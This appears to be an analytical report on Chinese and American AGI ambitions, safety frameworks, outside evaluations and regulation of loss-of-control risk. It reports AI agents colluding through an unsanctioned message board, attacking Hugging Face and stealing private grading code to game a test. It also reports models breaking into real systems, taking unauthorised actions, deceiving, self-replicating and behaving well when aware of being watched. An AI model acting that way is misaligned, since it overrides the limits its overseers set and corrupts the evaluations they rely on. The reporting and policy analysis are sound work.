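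Ding's evidence on China mostly predates ChatGPT, and the country has since adopted electric cars and factory robots very quickly. A count of universities with top researchers may also miss the technical colleges that train most engineers. Ding's theory is also harder to apply to AI, because it draws on technologies that took decades to have their full effect, and none of them could do the research that improved it. If recursive self-improvement works as its believers expect, a short lead in invention could grow faster than any rival could catch up through adoption. Beijing's programme is therefore more likely to succeed if AI progress is gradual than if AI speeds up its own development.

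### What the companies say about AGI

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly gives AGI research priority over commercial growth, although the company became famous abroad for cheap, capable open-weight models, which fit the picture of a practical Chinese industry. *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (Penghui Li, 2026) summarises a transcript of a four-hour investor meeting in which Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek was not competing for consumer traffic or corporate revenue and did not want to become the next ByteDance or Tencent. He expected progress to run from today's agents to models that learn continually from experience, and eventually to robots. Coding agents were a priority partly because they would speed up DeepSeek's own research.

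The transcript circulated informally, and the account is second-hand. But *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) also reports that Liang repeatedly told investors he was committed to AGI. Founders raising money have reason to overstate their ambitions, so how they spend it is better evidence.

Zhipu is the clearest case of a Chinese company pursuing AGI. In July 2026 its founder, Tang Jie, told staff in an internal letter that the company would concentrate on AGI research over short-term sales, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). His four priorities included "fully self-training" AI and safety. In September the company raised 33.5 billion yuan and assigned 60 per cent of it, nearly $3 billion, to recursive self-improvement, according to *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) on the Phoenix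 news site (凤凰网). Zhipu wants each model to build the environment in which its successor trains. The older model would generate training data, invent and check practice tasks, and improve the software that the new one runs on.

So far it has published results for the last of these. Zhipu had an agent build and tune the system that serves its GLM-5.3-Flash model to customers on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. In under two weeks, the agent tripled the amount of work the system could handle compared with the system's first working version. *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026), from the Shanghai outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻), adds that the cost per unit of output fell to about the level of mainstream Nvidia chips.

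The hardest part was telling the agent why something had gone wrong. A test of the whole system took hours and might show only that throughput had fallen by 20 per cent, not where the problem was. Tang's team therefore built many small, quick checks that the agent could run itself to find out whether a calculation was correct, where the time was going, and which option was faster under which conditions. In one case the agent traced a delay through two programming languages to a piece of code that was holding a lock and making other work wait. Fixing it cut the overhead from more than 30 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

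Tang wrote that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement but that "the smallest loop" now existed. People still set the goals, built the checks and reviewed every high-risk change. The software for Chinese chips was immature, and a first version leaves plenty of easy gains, so the tripling is less impressive than it sounds. A faster serving system frees chips for research, but it doesn't make the next model more capable. The work resembles what American laboratories were reporting at about the same time, but it covers a narrower range of tasks.

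*China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Levi Li, 2026) reports that by November Tang was calling self-improvement a critical path to AGI, while also warning of its risks to human oversight. The idea has spread well beyond Zhipu. In September, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published a report, "The Last AI Built by Humans". CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) describes the report's five stages.

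Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, has been as direct as DeepSeek. In a letter to staff at the end of 2025, its founder, Yang Zhilin, set the goal of overtaking Anthropic and becoming a world-leading AGI company. He played down user numbers as a target.

Alibaba is a much larger company, with shopping, delivery and cloud businesses, yet its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has made the strongest claims about AGI. In September 2025 he told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI was a certainty and only a beginning, and that the final goal was superintelligence that improves itself and surpasses people. He also used the speech to promote Alibaba's cloud services, which would supply the computing. As with Microsoft and Amazon, most of Alibaba's spending would make sense even if Wu were wrong.

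Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, is more relaxed. Its chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post by an independent writer on AI safety. The post gives the impression that Chinese companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect human-level AI but have not taken in the prospect of something far beyond it. This plausibly describes Tencent and perhaps DeepSeek, but it doesn't fit Wu's speech.

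Some of this ambition may be imitation. A contributor to ChinaFile argues that Chinese laboratories all began pursuing coding ability after Anthropic identified it as the key to self-improvement, and that they still take their idea of the frontier from Silicon Valley. A copied goal can still attract billions of yuan in investment, but it might change if American laboratories change theirs.

### State support for AGI

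In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The following month the city of Beijing issued measures to promote it. The city also backs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which was set up in 2020 by Zhu Songchun, a researcher who returned from the University of California. Zhu doubts that larger language models will lead to general intelligence and is trying to build agents that learn from little data, more like a child does.

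Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the five-year plan the first consequential national document to mention AGI. The plan encourages work on AI agents and robots "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". A separate list of scientific projects includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" under brain research.

The Chinese phrase is ambiguous. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, argues in DigiChina that it means AI with general uses and lacks the American emphasis on human-like intelligence. But the drafters seem to have meant a more ambitious and more general kind of AI that nobody has yet built. The next sentence of the passage deals separately with "general-purpose large language models", which already exist and need no pathway.

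Costigan is more persuasive about how much priority officials give AGI. The government's annual work report, published at the same time, set out tasks for 2026 without mentioning AGI. She concludes that officials regard AGI as a worthwhile long-term pursuit but don't want to stake everything on it. The plan sets no date for AGI, whereas AI Plus has targets for 2027 and 2030.

Beijing seems increasingly concerned about who can use China's best models. In July 2026 the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to these models, with options as far-reaching as barring public release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). In November the Party's theory journal published an essay on the dangers of an "intelligence explosion". These concerns don't show that Beijing wants to race for AGI, but they suggest it sees AI as more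 than a tool for factories.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

On public benchmarks, the gap is months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. It was the strongest open-weight model from any country. The gap is wider in some fields. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

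Chinese models have occasionally led on individual tests. Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. Within a day it had passed Anthropic's Fable 5 on a leaderboard for designing web pages and other user interfaces, which The Wire China called a first for a Chinese model.

These comparisons overstate China's position because they leave out stronger models that American companies have not released. Tang himself warned in January 2026 that the success of Chinese open models might be hiding a widening gap. Distillation from American models may also have narrowed the measured gap, although Brookings considers this only part of the explanation and points to innovations in Chinese developers' technical reports.

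Catching up this closely is expensive, and the steel mill could have used an older model, which suggests that Chinese laboratories want more than adequate tools for industry. But this doesn't prove they want AGI, because a company selling AI to programmers also needs a model nearly as good as Anthropic's.

### Choice, shortage or different actors?

One explanation for China's emphasis on applying AI is that its leaders prefer it. The timing supports this, at least for the government. Beijing launched Internet Plus, a programme for spreading the internet through industry, in 2015, and followed it with a national AI plan in 2017. That plan set targets for the size of the AI industry and aimed to make China a global leader by 2030. *Intelligent everything*, from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, says AI Plus continues that ambition. Washington did not impose broad controls on advanced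 chips until October 2022, so the controls cannot have caused the original policy.

Beijing's later conduct is also consistent with the view that it is prioritizing applications over AGI. When Washington loosened export controls on the H200, one of Nvidia's better chips, Brookings notes that the Chinese government limited imports to protect its own chip industry. A government that believed AGI was a few years away and would be decisive would have been more likely to take all the chips it could get. But Beijing could also have limited imports because it feared that Washington would cut off the supply again.

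The second explanation is that Chinese companies would pursue AGI as hard as American ones if they had the chips. Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave some of the best testimony for this view at a conference in Beijing in January 2026. He said that American companies had ten to a hundred times as much computing power and could devote much of it to next-generation research, while Chinese teams used most of theirs just to serve customers. He put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world within three to five years at 20 per cent and called that optimistic.

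The spending figures support his claim. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI and cloud computing over three years, and later suggested this would be too little. Amazon expects to spend about four times as much in 2026 alone. Zhipu's entire budget for self-improvement would cover less than two days of the four American giants' combined capital spending. Limited resources explain how much AGI research Chinese companies can do, and probably their interest in efficient models, but not why the government wants AI in crop breeding and elder care.

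The third explanation, that different people in China want different things, fits the evidence best. The State Council wants growth and a modern industrial base, while Liang, Tang and Yang want AGI. Alibaba wants to sell computing and also talks about superintelligence. These aims are reasonably compatible, because the government needs good models for AI Plus and the laboratories need customers, cheap electricity and official goodwill. The shortage of chips makes the country look more devoted to application than its laboratories are, because serving customers takes up computing power that the laboratories would otherwise use for research.

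The three accounts predict different outcomes if chips become plentiful, whether imported or made in China. If companies throughout the industry really prefer to work on applications, they will use the extra computing power to serve more customers. If a chip shortage is holding them back from pursuing AGI, the share of computing power used for training and automated research should rise sharply. OpenAI publishes some figures on how its researchers use computing power, and comparable figures from Zhipu or DeepSeek would be more informative than more letters from founders.

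The five-year plan calls for feasibility studies on "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, and how Beijing uses any cluster it builds will help show the government's priorities. If it divides the cluster among hospitals, manufacturers and small firms, its emphasis on application will look genuine. If it gives the whole cluster to one or two laboratories to train a frontier model, it will have moved much closer to those laboratories' goal of AGI. If it instead ordered them to drop AGI research and work on industrial tools, that would show that their ambitions had depended on official tolerance.

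## How do American companies and authorities treat the risk of losing control of AI?

The American companies most intent on building AGI also give some of the loudest warnings about losing control of it. They test their models for this risk and publish long reports on the results. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said the industry should slow down. The federal government also tests models but leaves nearly all precautions to the companies, and the binding rules on frontier AI come from the states.

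### How a safety framework works

A company safety framework sets out in advance what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. It names a capability threshold, a test of whether a model has reached it, and the safeguards the company will then put in place. The clearest example is the rules on weapons in Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. One threshold is whether a model can significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. In one test, people planned how to obtain such a weapon, some with the model's help and some without, and experts graded the plans.

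In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4, had reached this threshold, so it released the model with filters that block dangerous conversations and tightened the protection of the model's weights against theft. But Anthropic later disclosed in the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that its filters for these weapons had contained a gap that it had not noticed for eleven months.

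Loss of control fits this scheme less neatly. The closest threshold concerns automated research, because AI that rapidly improves AI could advance faster than people can supervise it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic set the threshold at twice the pace of progress before AI began to speed it up. No test can measure this directly, and the most useful tests of research tasks are no longer informative because the newest models score near the top. In August Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold, but was less confident than before. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July had already crossed it.

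For misalignment itself, Anthropic relies on a long argument instead of a single test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which runs to 186 pages, makes these main claims:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
- The faults that Anthropic knows about are unlikely to cause great harm.
- A severe hidden fault that affects everything a model does is very unlikely, and one that appears only in certain situations would probably do little harm.
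- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring, restricted access and human review of its code would probably stop it.

The third claim is the hardest to establish. Anthropic rates such a fault "very unlikely" based on four lines of evidence, but says two of them make it only "somewhat unlikely". Weak lines of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent, but these may not be, because a model that was good at hiding its aims might defeat more than one of them at once. Anthropic also acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and a model that behaves well because it knows it is being watched would pass them.

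In February, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low". It raised the rating to "low" in August, a change SiliconANGLE attributes to incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems.

Anthropic writes its own safety policy, judges whether it has complied and can change the terms. In February 2026 it dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its executives argued that it would achieve little by stopping if less careful rivals carried on. By August it had also revised the thresholds for automated research and for new kinds of weapon. The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have the same weakness, since each company judges its own compliance and can change the terms.

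### What METR concluded

In an outside review published by METR in October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. This was their best guess, based mainly on the limits of what the models could do and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

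An AI model might do no harm because it is not capable enough, because it does not pursue harmful aims, or because people catch it in time. METR's reason for agreeing about July is worrying because it depends on the first protection, which weakens as models become more capable. Its agreement is therefore little evidence about the models of 2027. The other two protections would have to improve quickly to replace the first.

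The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company could veto publication, but it removed nothing.

### The July incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of many agents that it had supposedly isolated from one another. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's research computers and retrieved private grading code.

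Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The fault resembles the one in the coin experiment, since the agents pursued something tied to success in the test instead of what the testers wanted. But these agents were far more capable and worked together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compared them to a "fanatically devoted collective".

People could stop the agents, so the incident was not a loss of control in the strict sense. It injured nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same fault could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers, and he thought this might be possible within 6 to 12 months. His forecast is speculative, but the incident shows that agents can coordinate an attack that no person requested.

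Anthropic has also had smaller incidents. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' real systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and later found the fourth among transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

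The false instructions make these cases look partly like human error, and Anthropic did blame its security. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also faults the models for motivated reasoning and for being willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It discusses a separate case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test that had deliberately given it internet access.

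The consequences for OpenAI began in August, when it said it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. On 30 September, METR's president testified about the Hugging Face incident at a Senate hearing on "rogue AI" (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

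California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI had called the incident a "warning shot". If the state wins, other developers will have a strong financial reason to isolate agents better during tests.

### September 2026

The debate reached the general public in the second week of September, when an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned of possible catastrophe. Amodei published his essay that Saturday, 12 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, notes that the essay came amid the same public outcry but was not necessarily a reply to the resignation.

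Amodei gave the Hugging Face incident as one reason for slowing down. The other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because researchers could learn little about the danger from the weak models of the time. Current models show both how alignment works and how it fails, so he argued that an extra year or two for research could greatly reduce the risk.

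He proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators employee-level access, so that others could check the companies' promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help them do this, because some coordination between competitors raises legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

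Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) also quotes him as saying that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-like access. Neither company promised to train fewer models or to set a maximum speed for its research. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training.

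Some critics saw the essay as a bid for market power. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said it made the case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. These are good reasons not to let Amodei write the rules, but weaker reasons to think he invented the danger, because more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had already raised it in July. IFP, a Washington think tank, recounts that they asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

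Anthropic has started to keep its promise. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. The team's six members can use almost the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company cannot veto their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

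A developer can still remove confidential details from an outside assessment. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking it.

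### Did development slow down?

AI releases showed little sign of slowing by early December. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are delaying releases, and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports this. But it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, only weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra had been due, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the same month.

A delayed release does not necessarily slow research either, because the company can still use the model internally. In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system, "Model 2", that was more capable than Mythos 5. Staff were already using it heavily to write software and generate training data.

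METR reported on 20 November that the length of task AI models can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months, with length measured by the time a skilled person would need. The trend began long before September, so it doesn't rule out a recent change of pace. However, Amodei (2026) hardly claims one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing in November that "now everything is happening faster".

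In that essay he rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but called for a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He added that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following such rules voluntarily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic was still racing to superintelligence (AI beyond human ability) to set a good example on safety, an example he considers "woefully inadequate".

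For now, American AI companies have mainly agreed to let outsiders observe their work and to hold back any model that does badly in the company's own safety tests. Both commitments are improvements, but neither would stop a company from speeding up its AI development.

### What the law requires

The main federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and directed it towards cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It tests American models under voluntary agreements and has found serious faults. In 2025, for example, it found that an attacker could take over the computer session of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed the fault within a business day. It has also reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models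 to obey instructions planted by an attacker. Both findings concern people attacking AI systems, not systems escaping control by themselves.

Oversight of new models under the June 2026 executive order is also voluntary. Soon after the order, Amodei called for mandatory testing for loss of control and automated research as well as for cyber and biological risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The companies have also signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general), which includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

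California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents.

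These laws mostly require companies to keep commitments they wrote themselves, and the incident rules have gaps. Under SB 53, loss of control is a reportable incident if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring is also reportable if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it would probably have to qualify under the second rule, and lawyers could dispute whether it did.

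Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI by early December 2026. The strictest of several proposals before it, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar companies from deploying the most advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme. In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. Khan (2026) discusses it alongside a plan that OpenAI published in June for turning recent and pending state laws into a federal framework. In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI argues that decisions about the pace of AI should be made through democratic processes, not by any one company.

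The companies' support for regulation depends on the details. In October *Politico* published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, under which the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording was imprecise and promised to rewrite it. In November, Amodei said that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. OpenAI's position is also mixed, since its president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund a political group that campaigns against separate state AI laws.

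### Why the White House resists new limits

Trump's main objection to limits, as his September remarks made clear, is that they would help China. Because the best Chinese models are only months behind, the United States could lose its lead if it alone delayed for a year. That would be a serious loss if AI brings military power or speeds up its own development. Amodei replies that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, particularly if it stops selling China advanced chips. His argument is more convincing for a few weeks of extra testing than for the extra year or two he would like.

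The administration also objects to a patchwork of state laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He argued that 50 different sets of rules would be hard to comply with, especially for start-ups. The argument is reasonable for AI rules in general, but weaker for SB 53, whose main duties don't apply to companies with under $500 million in revenue.

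Officials suspect that large companies ask for regulation to keep out competitors. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, the government should ask whom they would benefit. David Sacks later accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. The suspicion is fair, since a $10 million licence would be a small expense for Anthropic but perhaps more than a new rival could afford. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by applying the rules only to the largest developers, as California did.

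The government also has grounds to doubt the forecasts. In 2025 Sacks could point to predictions of rapid take-off that had not come true. Rules based on a wrong prediction might delay useful medicines and be hard to repeal. The incidents of 2026 weaken this argument because they actually happened. The White House has responded with voluntary testing, the accord and an agreement with Beijing to set up an incident channel, so it is not ignoring the danger. But a company that judges its model safe can still release it without federal permission, even if the government's testers disagree.

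## How do Chinese companies and authorities treat the risk of losing control of AI?

Chinese officials now warn openly that people might lose control of AI, and state-backed laboratories test for this risk. But the binding rules for Chinese companies mostly concern the content AI produces for the public, and the official documents on loss of control are advisory.

### The rules that bind

China still had no general AI law in early November 2026, as Caixin reported. Regulators write a separate rule for each technology or use that worries them, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls a "small-incision" approach. Older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information provide the legal basis for these rules.

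The most important of these rules dates from 2023. Before offering the Chinese public a chatbot capable of swaying opinion, a company must register it with the Cyberspace Administration and assess its security, above all its handling of political content. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images and video. According to Legal 500, in 2026 China introduced or began to apply rules on AI agents, companion chatbots and "deep synthesis" (realistic artificial voices, faces and video).

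Registration leaves a serious gap in guarding against loss of control, because the 2023 measures apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt models that a company only develops or uses internally. Zhipu's work on self-improving models, for example, would happen before release, so if an agent escaped during that work, the company would not yet have had to register anything.

Two other binding texts come somewhat closer. Research ethics rules that the Ministry of Science and Technology and other ministries issued in 2023 require outside experts to re-examine plans for highly autonomous decision-making systems where safety or health is at stake. The rules apply to research before release, but it is doubtful whether they cover an agent that writes code. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for the state to monitor AI risks more closely but sets no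 specific test for developers to pass.

Chinese developers' most immediate worry is usually political. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) argues that companies struggle to prioritize distant catastrophes when a chatbot's politically sensitive answer could endanger the business now.

### The governance framework

Chinese authorities discuss loss of control most fully in the AI Safety Governance Framework. The standards committee TC260 has published a version every September since 2024, under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. The first version warned that AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from people.

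Version 2.0, published in September 2025, kept the concern about self-replication and gave more attention to prevention. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points to a new appendix whose first principle for trustworthy AI is human control, with people keeping the final decision at critical stages. The drafters suggested two measures for extreme situations, "circuit breakers" that would stop a system automatically and "one-click control" that would let a person stop it at once. They also recommended keeping sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes and wrote that it had brought existential risks into policy.

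But the framework covers nearly thirty risks and gives little idea of which the Party would act on first. Control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and Sheehan and Singer do not expect that to change.

They also asked whether TC260 had written version 2.0 mainly to impress foreigners, in which case it would reveal little about what regulators plan to do. Some evidence supported this, including an official English translation and calls for international cooperation. But the committee released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations General Assembly the following week, and the first version had already led to Chinese technical standards. They concluded that version 2.0 was written mainly for a domestic audience.

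The first version shows how advice can turn into rules. Four months after publishing it, TC260 drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and some of those on labelling AI-generated content are now in force. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard that would grade AI risks by how intelligent a system is, what it is for and how widely people use it. A regulator for hospitals or power stations could then set stricter requirements for the higher grades. But labelling serves the Party's oldest concern about AI, so its quick progress is only modest evidence that circuit breakers will become compulsory.

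Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI is already showing signs of accelerating its own progress through recursive self-improvement, and calls for vigilance about whether its speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. Two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a Chinese standards committee was describing the danger in much the same terms as Amodei. But the framework also makes AI innovation the first priority, and its preface does not suggest slowing down.

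The new version of the framework has a separate appendix of about ten pages on AI agents. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained on Chinese state television that the appendix was included because models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so their mistakes could now affect the physical world. Wen acknowledged that the framework is not mandatory but compared it to a ruler with which regulators can measure a company. A developer that needs the regulator's approval for its next model therefore has good reason to take the framework seriously.

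Officials admit that testing is incomplete. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre said that China lacks routine tests for polluted training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. The gaps Wang listed did not include tests of whether a model deceives its developers or resists being shut down. Li Yangchun, of a research institute that helped draft the framework, described a system that would combine companies' own tests with outside checks and spot checks by regulators. Compulsory spot checks would go further than anything the American government does.

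### What Chinese laboratories have tested

Chinese researchers have run such tests themselves. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether two open-weight AI models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, could copy themselves. The researchers gave each model software that let it run commands on a computer, then told it to make a working copy of itself. Meta's model succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. Because the researchers had asked for the copies, the results don't show whether the models tend to copy themselves unprompted.

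Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large state-backed institution, published a much broader evaluation in July 2025. It tested 18 models from Chinese and foreign developers for seven kinds of risk:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- uncontrolled AI research
- strategic deception
- self-replication
- collusion between AI agents

The researchers set two limits for the risks. A model that crossed the "yellow line" had shown an early warning sign, and one that crossed the "red line" posed a danger they considered intolerable. To classify a model, they considered the setting in which someone might use it, who or what might cause the harm, and which abilities the harm would require.

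No model crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled research either, but most crossed it for persuasion. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, crossed it for deception or self-replication. The researchers could not rule out that most of the models had crossed it for biological and chemical weapons. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, notes that these findings resembled what American developers had reported about their own models.

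They describe the models of mid-2025, which could do far less than today's. The laboratory issued an update in February 2026 that covered five of the risks and added harder tests, including one of agents that expand their own tools and memories. But the update also came well before Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, so neither report is good evidence about China's best current models.

Zhou Bowen, who directs the laboratory, sums up its approach as the AI-45° Law, under which capability and safety should rise together, following a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. Capability and safety have no common unit of measurement, so the law works better as a slogan than as a test of a laboratory's compliance. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* credits Zhou with supporting some of the largest and best safety research in China, but rates the solutions less highly.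 The laboratory's SafeWork-R1 project was supposed to produce a model that was safe by design, but its training method doesn't seem fundamentally different from the usual one.

Other senior scientists take the problem seriously but have not agreed on a remedy. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest models, but later argued for strengthening defenses instead of limiting AI's power. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of the field in China, sees a basic conflict between intelligence and control, because a machine needs some freedom to behave intelligently. He said in 2022 that people had already lost control of AI while it was still rudimentary, but he meant that neural networks were unpredictable, which is a much weaker kind of lost control than scientists now fear.

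### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Several of these institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its members include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Logogram finds that the Beijing academy, despite Huang's warnings, has produced little safety research compared with the Shanghai laboratory.

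The association gives foreign governments and researchers a point of contact. The *Foreign Affairs* article recommends including the association's experts in talks with Washington because they combine technical knowledge with access to officials. But the association is a network of existing institutions, so it cannot demand a company's unreleased model or stop a launch. The American testing centre has no power over releases either, but it is part of the government.

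The association may also lose its diplomatic role. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new international body, now called the World AI Cooperation Organization, would replace it as China's main channel for AI safety work abroad. That body was established in Shanghai in 2026. An organisation of many governments could help negotiate standards, but the members' laboratories would still have to do the testing.

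### What companies publish

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish safety frameworks like Anthropic's by the Paris summit the following February. At the end of 2025, METR listed twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, and neither Zhipu nor any other Chinese company was among them.

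The 17 companies that signed the domestic pledge of December 2024 promised safety work in more general terms. DeepSeek has said the most about its results. In September 2025 it published a safety assessment of its R1 model in *Nature*, mainly about harmful answers and attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Lee notes that DeepSeek reportedly also tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish those results.

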